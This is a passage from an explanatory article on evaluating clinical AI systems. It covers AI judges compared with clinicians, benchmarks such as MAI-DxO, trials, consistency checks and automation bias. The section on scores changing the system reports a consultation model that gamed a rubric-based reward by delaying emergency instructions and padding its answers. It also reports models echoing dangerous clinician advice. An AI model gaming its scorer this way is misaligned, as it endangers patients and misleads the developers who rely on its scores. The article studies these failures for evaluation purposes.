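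The criterion also makes a difference, as Diekmann and colleagues found when five models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The review by Genovese and colleagues gives the models' average accuracy against the middle verdict of three experts:

| What the models judged | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Agreement with scientific consensus | 97.6% |
| Inappropriate or incorrect content | 95.4% |
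| Likelihood of harm | 78.6% |
| Extent of harm | 70.0% |
| Missing content | 68.2% |
| Empathy | 48.6% |

Serious problems were rare in these answers, so even the high figures don't prove that the models would catch most such problems. In a separate test, however, the models recognised almost all of 35 plausible but deliberately false answers. They were good at checking a claim in the text against well-known facts, but worse at noticing something missing or estimating what would happen to the patient.

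An AI judge that scores a criterion well in one kind of text may not do so in another. In Pakull and colleagues' study, the judges' scores for succinctness were far from the experts' for summaries of clinical reports but close to them for nursing summaries. Collaco and colleagues cite a study of answers to community health workers' questions in which the best AI judge did as well as people on only four of 11 criteria.

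These studies used different models, languages and measures, so they can't show how much each feature of a task affects agreement between AI judges and clinicians. But the favourable results mostly come from tasks where someone had already supplied the answer or the rules for finding it. A judge would have much less guidance when assessing original treatment advice for an unusual patient. Such advice is also where a system is most likely to use information its raters lack.

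### Screening judges before experts see them

Clinicians' time is expensive, so it makes sense to reject obviously unsuitable judges first. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) propose a series of checks that don't require known correct answers. They tested the checks on an AI coach for dental hygiene students, using 200 invented scenarios, two versions of the coach built on different small models, and five judges.

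The developers first decide what to measure and use ordinary software for anything it can check. They look for missing or constant scores, then compare judges that run on their own computers with commercial ones. They also test whether a judge favours models from its own family, and whether the choice between two systems depends on which judge they use.

The checks found that the length limit had cut off some of the coach's answers and that one commercial judge reported invented facts that no other judge found. They also prevented an overconfident conclusion. One version of the coach scored higher in 29 of 35 combinations of judge and criterion, but under the researchers' rules the difference was not reliable on any criterion.

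Screening can't show that the judges are right, because they may all make the same mistake. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge this, and no dental hygiene expert had graded the answers. Their rule for keeping a judge also makes a bad judge more likely to pass a small test than a large one. A judge passes if the data show no clear difference between its agreement with the commercial judges and the commercial judges' agreement with each other. With fewer scenarios, the estimates are less certain and a difference is harder to detect.

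### Validating a judge

A judge that passes the screening still needs a comparison with clinicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues set out what this should involve, and their recommendations can be arranged in the following order:

1. Define the judge's task, the patients and the setting, and fix everything that affects its verdicts, including the model version, prompt, rubric and example answers. In one audit of commercial note-taking software, changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If the vendor updates the model, the hospital has a new judge.
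2. Decide in advance how well the judge must perform for its intended use.
3. Have several clinicians apply the same rubric to the same cases, without seeing the judge's scores or each other's. This shows how much of the judge's disagreement with clinicians is normal variation between clinicians.
4. Decide for each criterion what a disagreement means. Whether a note includes an instruction to seek emergency care has a right answer, so the clinicians should settle it. Whether a note is complete enough may not, and then the question is whether the judge's verdicts fall within the range of the clinicians'.
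5. Report the results for each criterion separately, with the full table of hits, misses and false alarms. Show the cases where clinicians agreed apart from those where they split.
6. Have clinicians review a random sample of the answers the judge passed, without telling them its verdict. In a study of mammogram reading, wrong suggestions from an AI system roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.
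7. Repeat the checks after release. Re-scoring a fixed set of labelled cases shows whether the judge has changed, and reviewing new cases shows whether it still works on current patients.

When errors are rare, comparing a judge with clinicians requires a large sample. To show with 95% confidence that a judge catches more than 90% of unsafe answers, evaluators need at least 29 unsafe answers, even if the judge catches them all (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If 1% of answers are unsafe, a random sample would need about 2,900 answers to include 29 unsafe ones. Evaluators can add known high-risk cases instead, but should report them separately, because the errors in them may be easier or harder to find than those that occur in practice.

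Abou Mrad and colleagues present these requirements as proposals that still need testing, although some are simply good practice in any diagnostic study.

### When the scores change the system

A validated judge can become unreliable once developers use its scores to improve the system. Suppose a note-taking system sometimes leaves out the instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the judge's rubric doesn't cover follow-up instructions. A developer who picks the highest-scoring prompt may get one that causes this omission more often. The judge would be as accurate as before on the old notes, but it would miss more errors in the new ones.

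Chance also makes the winning prompt look better than it is. If 20 prompts are equally good and each one's average score has a standard error of two points, the highest-scoring prompt will typically score almost four points above the average. Testing it on new cases removes this inflation, but not a bias that the judge would repeat on those cases.

Pakull and colleagues had AI judges choose the better of two discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model. Replacing the expert panel with an AI judge changed the winner in 41.7% of comparisons. When the researchers swapped the order of the summaries, every judge switched its vote to the model's summary more often than to the person's. A developer relying on these biased judges might conclude that the model wrote better summaries than doctors when the experts disagreed.

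Training gives a system even more opportunity to exploit the judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a medical consultation model that earned points for each rubric item it satisfied. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and make up the points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than before training when scored on physician-written criteria that the developers had kept out of training. In another study, judges given the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it rated the model's answers as less factually correct.

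A system can also score higher on safety partly by becoming less useful. One prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to the main judge, but by only 13.1 according to a judge from another model family. It also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

This is why Abou Mrad and colleagues want independent assessors to compare the old and new versions after any change prompted by a judge's scores. The assessors would not know which version was which or how the judge had scored either one. If the developers use the results to make further revisions, they need new cases for the next test.

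For high-risk uses, they would also require a trial in the workflow where clinicians will use the system. They would compare a model trained on the judge's labels with an otherwise identical one trained on clinicians' labels. None of the clinical training studies they reviewed had made that comparison with patients and independent clinical measures. This would be a lot of work for a small change to a prompt, and they accept lighter tests when the risk is low and the change is easy to reverse.

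### Cases where the clinicians are wrong

This procedure measures how closely a judge agrees with clinicians, so it can't show that the judge is reliable on cases the clinicians get wrong. In the angioedema case, a judge that accepted icatibant would score lower, and the three physicians might rewrite its prompt to correct the supposed error.

The Johannesburg study suggests this happens in practice. Bassett and colleagues took the 20 cases where the AI systems as a group disagreed most with the specialist panels, and had the hospital study's most senior panels diagnose them again. When the jury used these new diagnoses as the reference, nine of the ten AI systems scored higher than the original panels. The jury had probably marked some correct diagnoses as wrong, and even as dangerous, because their original reference diagnoses were mistaken.

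The evidence is limited because there were only 20 cases and the senior panels could see the diagnoses made by both the AI systems and the first panels. But calibrating the jury could not have revealed the problem, because the calibration scores came from the same panels that made the original diagnoses.

Written records contain mistakes too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 reference notes from two public collections with the consultations they described. Every note had at least one important discrepancy, with averages of 7.1 and 10.7 per note in the two collections. A judge that correctly noticed these discrepancies would appear wrong in any study that treated the notes as correct.

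Some of a judge's apparent errors may therefore be worth rechecking. Genovese and colleagues describe one judge that flagged inaccuracies human reviewers had missed, such as drugs wrongly included in an answer about asthma. In the surgery assistant study, the judge rejected 50 answers that the physicians had accepted, three of them mainly because they lacked a safety warning or advice about when to get help. The study treats the physicians' verdicts as correct in all 50 cases. Another physician's opinion would not necessarily settle who was right, though for some clinical questions a later test result could.

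## Tests that do not rest on a rater's opinion

An evaluator can sometimes test a system without asking anyone what they think of its answers. A biopsy may confirm a diagnosis, or a trial may show whether patients did better. Two answers may contradict each other, or the evaluator may know about an error because she planted it. Most of these tests still require people to make judgements, but these are usually easier than marking the answer.

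### Confirmed diagnoses

Microsoft tested its diagnostic system MAI-DxO on cases where doctors had already established the diagnosis, and published the results in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The main set was 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how an earlier version of the test worked.

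The system starts with two or three sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single final diagnosis. A second model, called the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only if the system asks for it. A third model scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, where 4 or 5 counts as correct.

MAI-DxO makes one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient admitted for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, working alone, suspected that antibiotics were the cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for an estimated $795.

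In the 2026 results, MAI-DxO solved 83% of the complex cases. Physicians solved 36% if they could look things up in books and online, and 22% if they could not, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On a second set of more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

MAI-DxO's lead depends partly on whether the physicians could use references. It was right 3.8 times as often as physicians without references, but 2.3 times as often as those with them. The physicians also worked alone, and in the 2025 version all 21 were generalists, who would normally refer many of these patients to a specialist. The results are strong evidence that MAI-DxO beats a single generalist on hard written cases, but Microsoft did not compare it with a team of specialists.

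MAI-DxO's work-ups also cost less than the physicians', according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). A version tuned to save money still scored 81%. These costs are estimates. The 2025 version priced each visit at $300 and took test prices from one US health system's list. Such estimates can show that one strategy orders fewer expensive tests than another, but they leave out the risk and discomfort of testing and the wait for results.

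No physician had to decide whether MAI-DxO's reasoning was sound, but the two supporting models could still affect its score. One of them, the judge, had an easy task because it was given the correct diagnosis. In the 2025 version, its verdicts differed from those of Microsoft's physicians on only five of 112 diagnoses, and the physicians considered four of those five verdicts too strict.

The gatekeeper is harder to check. If the system orders a test that the real patient never had, the gatekeeper makes up a result that fits the case. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its replies objected to eight and found none that gave away the diagnosis. But a made-up result can only reflect what the gatekeeper predicts the test would show, so a system that orders an unusual and very informative test might get an uninformative result.

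The complex cases also included no healthy patients, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms. A system that diagnosed hereditary angioedema in everyone with a swollen throat would be right about the woman with the low C4, and its errors would show only if the test set also included people with ordinary allergic reactions.

Any test of this kind also leaves out patients whose disease nobody recognised, because a case can enter the set only if a doctor eventually thought of the disease and confirmed it. These are the patients a system better than every doctor might help most.

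### Diagnoses taken from the medical record

Most patients never have a biopsy or another decisive test, so evaluators often take the final diagnosis from the record. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) did this for 76 patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. Their paper, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, is the April study in *Science* that *Reason* reported on. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages. The table gives the share of lists that included the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

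| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The differences were statistically significant only at the first two stages. On admission, o1's lead over the better physician came to two patients.

Physicians assigned all these scores. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that two other attending physicians read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and agreed on the final diagnosis. The same two physicians then scored the lists without knowing who had written them. The scores therefore depended on their judgement of both what the patient had and how close each list came to it.

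The graders, who knew what later tests and visits had shown, were still in a much better position than the three physicians who rejected icatibant. They also had more information than o1 and its competitors, which were given only what the record contained at each stage. An evaluator can make a rater stronger than the system by giving the rater later information that the system lacks. This method fails if the treating doctors never found the real disease, because the record will then contain their mistake.

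The marks were also fairly rough, since the two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists (kappa 0.51). Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues conclude that the blinding worked, since one grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%. The blinding was good but probably not perfect, because the first grader correctly identified the source of 15.2%. If that is a share of all the lists, more than nine in ten of this grader's guesses were right.

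The emergency cases were one of six experiments, and physicians marked the answers in most of the others too. The claim in the paper's abstract that the model outperformed physicians in all six is a little too strong. On six diagnostic vignettes, the model's median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using ordinary references, but the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The model also did not name significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss.

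The emergency experiment tested second opinions on paper. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, made this point in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, where he objected to the phrase "emergency room decisions" in a press release. Doctors in an emergency department mostly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and whether to admit the patient. The earlier version of the study also included only patients the hospital had admitted, so the test would not show whether the model could spot a patient whom doctors had wrongly sent home.

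### Patient outcomes

A more direct test is whether patients do better when their clinicians have the tool. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial of this kind in 16 Kenyan clinics. The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private provider in and around Nairobi. Kim (2026) also writes about Penda's AI tool in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* describes an earlier version, in which a clinician pressed a button to send parts of the patient's record to GPT-4. GPT-4 then returned comments on possible diagnoses, missing tests and treatment.

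Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without the tool, enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, and counted treatment failures within 14 days. Treatment failure covered several kinds of bad event, and experts decided which events qualified.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and in 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of failure were instead 23% lower with the tool, but this result was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher). If treatment fails in 2.0% of patients without the tool, that interval ranges from about nine fewer failures per 1,000 patients to about two more.

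The trial found no sign that the tool was unsafe, and the researchers concluded that any benefit was probably modest. That seems fair for the group as a whole, but a trial like this compares two groups of patients and does not grade the tool's answers. The overall results might have looked the same if the tool had given excellent advice that clinicians ignored, or useful advice in some cases and harmful advice in others.

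The feasibility study of AMIE, Google's conversational diagnostic system, followed patients for longer but had no comparison group. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues had clinicians watch all 100 conversations live, ready to stop any that became unsafe, but the clinicians never had to stop one. In 90% of cases, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the diagnosis in the patient's record eight weeks later.

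Both results are encouraging but limited. If 3% of such conversations became unsafe, 100 conversations would still pass without a stop about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). Incorporation bias may also have raised the 90% figure, because a physician who had read AMIE's conversation could have adopted a wrong diagnosis from it.

A randomised trial does not necessarily measure patient outcomes. In the ALLIANCE trial, 82 physicians at seven hospitals in two countries diagnosed complex rheumatology cases. Some used Prof. Valmed, a certified diagnostic support system, and the others used conventional search tools. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) gives the results:

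| | With Prof. Valmed | With conventional tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right first diagnosis before using the tools | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| Right first diagnosis afterwards | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

The software saved almost two minutes per case and made no detectable difference to accuracy. The endpoint was the physicians' accuracy, so the trial could not show whether patients would have been better or worse off. It also tested physicians using the software rather than the software alone. A good system can do badly in that setting if physicians don't know when to trust it.

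### Why outcomes reveal so little about single answers

Outcomes take a long time to measure. Penda's patients needed only 14 days of follow-up, but the report came out in July 2026, a year after the last enrolment. For a cancer treatment, the follow-up alone may take five years. By the time results are available, the developers have usually replaced the model.

Outcomes are also noisy, because many patients recover after bad advice and some get worse after good advice. An evaluator who judged each piece of advice by that patient's outcome would mostly be measuring luck. Suppose a tool's advice is wrong for 10% of patients, and treatment fails in 6% of patients who get wrong advice and 2% of those who get right advice. If a patient's treatment fails, the chance that the advice was wrong rises from 10% to 25% (0.006 / 0.024). If the patient recovers, it falls only to 9.6%.

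The third problem is that we see only the outcome of the choice that was made. If a doctor rejects the advice to give icatibant and the woman's swelling goes down by itself, her recovery doesn't show that the advice was wrong. A trial solves this on average, because the group without the tool shows roughly what would have happened to the other group without it. But a trial doesn't show what would have happened to any single patient, so developers can't use it to work out which answers to correct.

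Rare harms are where the noise matters most. To estimate how many patients each of two equal groups needs, let p₁ be the rate of harm without the tool and p₂ the rate with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level,

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Suppose one patient in 1,000 suffers a serious harm, and a tool halves that rate. Then p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.0005, and each group needs about 47,000 patients. The trial would be almost ten times as large as the one in Kenya.

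Even 94,000 patients are too few if researchers randomise clinicians instead of patients. One clinician's patients tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between their results. The clinicians in Kenya had about 94 patients each, so a correlation of only 0.01 would nearly double the required sample, to about 181,000 patients.

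More common events are easier to study, but can still require large trials. Detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 10,800 patients per group before this correction, more than twice the number in the Kenyan trial. The lack of a significant result there is therefore weak evidence against a benefit of that size.

### Contradictory answers

Evaluators can also find errors without waiting for an outcome, by checking whether a system's answers are consistent. If it gives opposite answers to two questions that must have the same answer, at least one is wrong, and evaluators can tell this without knowing which. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) proposed this test in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* for systems whose answers people cannot mark.

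Researchers have tested AI systems for inconsistent answers in chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that a sports record would get better and then worse over the years, which is impossible for a record. A model deciding on bail refused it to a defendant, but granted it after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. A person who could not beat the chess engine or forecast the sports record can still see that each of these is a mistake.

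Clinical advice allows the same kinds of check:

- Rewording. The tool's diagnosis shouldn't change if the evaluator converts the blood results into other units or lists the symptoms in a different order.
- Complements. If the tool puts the chance of hereditary angioedema at 70% and, in a separate conversation, puts the chance that it is something else at 50%, the two add up to 120%. At least one must be wrong by 10 points or more.
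- Direction. Adding a brother with similar swellings shouldn't make the tool think that the hereditary disease is less likely.

If a tool contradicts itself on a share d of pairs of equivalent questions, at least d/2 of its answers are wrong. For example, if it contradicts itself on 12% of pairs, at least 6% of its answers are wrong.

Contradictions set no maximum on a tool's error rate, because the tool can be wrong in the same way every time. Suppose it has learned a misconception, such as that every swollen throat is an allergy, which makes it wrong on 8% of cases however the evaluator words them. It guesses on another 8% and gets half of those right, so it is wrong on 12% of cases overall. Only the guesses produce contradictions, on 4% of pairs of reworded cases. Each contradiction shows that at least one of the two answers is wrong, so the check establishes an error rate of at least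 2% but detects none of the errors caused by the misconception.

Consistent answers are therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and weaker still if developers train the system to be consistent. That training could remove contradictions by making the system right more often or by making it repeat its mistakes. The number of contradictions also does not measure how good a system is overall, since the chess engine made errors that a beginner could recognise and would still have beaten any human player.

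An apparent contradiction may also not be an error. If surgery and radiotherapy are equally defensible for a patient, a tool that recommends surgery in one conversation and radiotherapy in another has not necessarily made a mistake, though patients might reasonably want more stable advice. Different answers also show an error only if the two questions are equivalent. Someone has to decide whether they are, but this is usually much easier than deciding on the treatment. For example, most physicians can tell that two C4 results in different units show the same level, even if they have forgotten what a low level means.

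### Planted errors and removed facts

A tool that ignores the patient's details and always gives the same answer will pass rewording tests, so evaluators also need to test changes that should alter the answer. They can plant a fact or an error in a real patient record, and because they made the change, they know what the tool should detect.

An evaluator could add an ACE inhibitor to the medicines listed for the woman with angioedema. Good advice must then tell her to stop taking it, because these drugs can trigger attacks. The evaluator needs to know only that fact, not how to diagnose or treat the disease. Simple software can do a first check by searching the advice for the drug's name. The evaluator could also enter her weight in pounds where the record says kilograms, and check whether the tool flags the number before calculating a dose.

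An evaluator can also test how the tool handles missing information. If the evaluator deletes the C4 and C1 inhibitor results, the tool should request them or report less certainty. If it still writes that blood tests have confirmed the disease, it has fabricated a result. An answer that neither requests nor fabricates anything is harder to mark. The study that cut off patients' messages needed raters to decide whether the answers were cautious enough.

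The test should include the original of each altered record, because a tool that flags every weight would catch all the planted mistakes and be useless in a clinic. With 100 altered records and their 100 originals, the evaluator can calculate both sensitivity and specificity. If the tool catches 90 of the 100 planted errors, its sensitivity to errors of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 95%, because chance still matters at that sample size.

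Planting known errors can also measure the raters. Fox and colleagues used this method to show that AI judges rarely notice missing facts, and a hospital could mix flawed answers in with the real ones its physicians review. The results also give a rough estimate of how many real errors the reviewers missed. Suppose a hospital plants 20 errors in a set of notes, and reviewers find 16 of them along with 12 errors that were already there. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers have found 80% of both, so there were 15 real errors and three remain.

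The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that reviewers find real errors as often as planted ones. If they find real errors only half as often, the 12 they found are 40% of the total, so there were 30 real errors and 18 remain. Planted errors are probably easier to find, because people invent mistakes they can recognise and a clumsy change may not fit the rest of the record. Evaluators can reduce the problem by planting copies of errors that systems have really made, although they can only copy errors that someone has found.

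Planting errors works best with errors that people understand but often overlook. It can show that a tool or a rater fails to catch a known danger. Experts can't plant errors that none of them could recognise, so the method can't show how a tool does on those.

Evaluators can partly get around this limit by hiding facts from the system. If an evaluator has a patient's confirmed diagnosis and hides everything that happened after the first hour, the remaining problem may be too hard for any physician, but the evaluator still knows the answer. The three stages in the emergency study worked in much the same way. This method is limited to diseases that somebody eventually confirmed.

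### Interrogation, simulated practice and monitoring

Jack Gallifant and Danielle Bitterman, who study AI in medicine, proposed in 2025 that evaluators go beyond exam-style tests and use interrogation, simulated practice and continuous monitoring. The proposal is sensible because the three parts resemble methods that fail in different ways, but evaluators would still need known answers.

Interrogation can expose contradictions in a system's answers, even when nobody can grade those answers. It is less reliable if the examiner only forms an impression of the answers. In the sandwiching experiments, people who questioned a model often became more confident in its wrong answers. It would be safer for the examiner to ask a fixed set of reworded and altered questions and for software to count the contradictions.

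Simulated practice can include emergencies that a hospital sees once in ten years, and evaluators can run the same patient twice with different treatments. But a simulated patient's responses depend on what its builders believe, or on the output of a model like MAI-DxO's gatekeeper. If the builders believed that adrenaline works in hereditary angioedema, a simulated patient with the condition would recover on it, and a tool that correctly recommended icatibant would score no higher than one that recommended adrenaline. Simulation is therefore better for testing whether a system collects the right information and avoids known dangers than for testing knowledge that the builders lack.

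Continuous monitoring uses real patients and doesn't require anyone to predict what will go wrong. How quickly it detects a harm depends on the harm's size. Suppose a hospital treats 50,000 patients a year, and 50 of them normally suffer a serious event. If a new tool doubles the rate, the hospital should notice within months. If the tool raises the rate by a fifth, the expected total is 60, but the hospital would reach 60 or more by chance in about one year out of ten without the tool.

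A rise might also have another cause, such as a bad flu season or a change in staff. A hospital group can partly control for this by introducing the tool at its clinics in random order and comparing clinics that have it with those still waiting. It should also record which model version produced each piece of advice, since a mid-year update would otherwise mix two versions in the same count.

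## Clinicians as checkers of decision-support tools in use

Hospitals usually introduce decision-support tools assuming that a clinician will review each recommendation and catch the bad ones. To test this assumption, a hospital has to record what the clinician decided for each patient before seeing the advice, what the tool advised, and what the clinician finally did. Once the right answer is known, the hospital can count how often clinicians changed their decisions for better or worse after seeing the advice.

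Suppose a hospital keeps this record for 1,000 yes/no decisions:

| First decision | Tool's advice | Patients | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 740 | 740 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 40 |
| Wrong | Right | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 860 |

The clinicians alone were right about 800 patients. The advice led to 80 helpful changes and 20 harmful ones, raising their accuracy from 80% to 86%. But the tool alone was right about 900 patients. The clinicians corrected only 40 of its 100 wrong recommendations and rejected 80 of its 900 correct ones, so accuracy was four points lower than if they had accepted every recommendation.

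The more accurate a tool is, the fewer of its good recommendations clinicians can reject before their review lowers overall accuracy. If they correct 40% of the bad recommendations and the tool is right 90% of the time, their review raises accuracy only if they reject fewer than 4.4% of the good ones. If the tool is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to 0.4%. This calculation counts all errors equally, but a hospital might reasonably accept many needless rejections to prevent one fatal dose.

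The hospital also needs a reference standard better than the clinicians' own opinions. Otherwise, a physician who rejects icatibant in the angioedema case could get credit for catching an error.

### Too little trust and too much

The best-known evidence that physicians can fail to benefit from a better model comes from a trial by Goh and colleagues. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that physicians using GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 92% for GPT-4 alone. Physicians with only ordinary references scored 74%, so access to the model hardly helped. The physicians using GPT-4 scored far below the deference baseline of 92%, but this doesn't show that they saw good advice and rejected it, because some may never have asked the question that would have produced it.

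In Goh's second trial, which tested decisions about patient management, physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. The similar scores could mean that physicians followed the model closely, or that they corrected about as many errors as they introduced. Only a record of their first and final decisions could show which happened. Both trials used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so they don't show how physicians would do with a current model.

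Physicians can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it properly. In a trial in Lahore by Qazi and colleagues, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could consult an AI system. All had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate its answers. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions. In one case, the AI system suggested the wrong neurological disease and cited muscle test results that the physicians had never been given.

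Physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others (Bihorac, 2026, *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*). If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, the bad advice lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped, but it clearly did not stop bad advice from lowering scores.

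Explanations may not help much either. Bihorac also describes a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. When the clinicians saw systematically biased AI predictions, their accuracy fell 11.3 percentage points below their unaided baseline. Showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used did little to restore their accuracy. Experience does not fully protect clinicians, since the accuracy of experienced radiologists halved in the mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues.

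These experiments measure the effect of bad advice, not whether a tool is harmful overall. If a tool were wrong in 5% of cases and its errors lowered accuracy on those cases by 23 points, the loss would be about 1.2 points across all patients. An average gain slightly larger than that in the other 95% of cases would outweigh it. But clinicians who rarely see an error may be less alert than participants in a trial where half the suggestions are wrong.

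Personal experience is a poor way to learn how far to trust a tool. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Robert Wachter, a physician who has written a book on AI in health care, recalls the Stanford legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair to hold a physician liable for missing an error when the AI was right the last 20 times. A tool that is wrong 5% of the time will get 20 answers in a row right about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), so such a run is weak evidence that the next answer is safe.

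### When the tool follows the clinician

A second opinion is most useful if it is independent, but clinicians may tell a tool what they suspect before asking for its view. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested the effect of doing so, using 61 published hospital cases and 21 configurations of eight models. The configurations differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before answering.

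Each model first assessed the case alone. It then received the case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. The expert version of the list included the correct diagnosis. The misleading version left it out and recommended steps, some of them dangerous, that an inexperienced clinician might take.

The expert list raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of this gain probably came from copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the list. The misleading list lowered the share by 5.4 points on average. GPT-4o, one of the older models, had a drop of 29.8 points, but Gemini 3 Pro showed no significant decline at either reasoning setting.

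Models that resisted a wrong diagnosis could still repeat dangerous advice. When the misleading clinician recommended steps that other clinicians had rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of them, GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro at its highest 11.1%. A tool that repeats a clinician's mistake could be worse for her than no tool, because the mistake then appears to be supported by a second opinion.

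Suppose a clinician misdiagnoses 20 of 100 patients, and a tool working alone would diagnose 16 of those 20 correctly. Each of those 16 disagreements would give her a chance to reconsider. If seeing her diagnosis first makes the tool repeat it in four of those 16 cases, she gets only 12 warnings, and the tool seems to confirm her error in the other four.

Lopez and colleagues found two ways to reduce the problem. Running a model 20 times and keeping only recommendations that appeared in more than half the answers cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% on average. Telling the model that the clinician was unsure restored the lost diagnostic accuracy in the three models tested, while keeping the benefit of good input.

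The tool could also give its own answer before it sees the clinician's, and then respond to her reasoning. Her first decision would still go on record, and the hospital would also have the tool's independent answer. Models newer than those tested may be harder to mislead, since more reasoning helped in some of the model families. The misleading clinicians were artificial, so the study doesn't show how often clinicians mislead these tools in hospitals.

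### A system designed for review

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of the conversational system AMIE into which Google researchers built physician review. g-AMIE interviews the patient but may not give individual medical advice. A separate model checks each reply and removes any diagnosis or treatment recommendation. The system then writes up the case, with proposed diagnoses, a plan and a draft message to the patient.

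A primary care physician later reviews this material on a screen called the clinician cockpit. The full conversation appears beside the note, so the physician can check the note against it. She can edit the note and the message, and then either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient gets no advice until the physician has decided, and she remains accountable for that advice.

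The researchers tested the design in 60 scenarios with trained patient actors. They compared g-AMIE with one group of physicians who had less than five years of independent practice and another of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, both groups were barred from giving advice and had their cases reviewed by a more experienced physician. Blinded physician raters judged g-AMIE better than either group at taking histories, summarising cases and proposing diagnoses and plans. The final decisions after review were also better when g-AMIE had prepared the case.

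That comparison changes who prepares the case but keeps the physician's review, so it is better evidence about g-AMIE's preparation than about the review. Measuring the review would require comparing the draft with the approved version and counting the errors the physician removed or added. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians, who were working in an unfamiliar way. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many measures, perhaps because they were more used to this kind of interview.

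Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took physicians less time than full consultations had taken in earlier work. But a physician who reads a finished case may anchor on its conclusions, and she can't easily notice a question that nobody asked the patient. In one real output reproduced in the paper, the note did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. The system ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, so its scores probably understate what a current version could do.

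### Whether AI would do better without the physician

In August 2026, *JAMA* published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health policy adviser, with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI alone is likely to do better than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI, at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for some clinical workflows by 2030.

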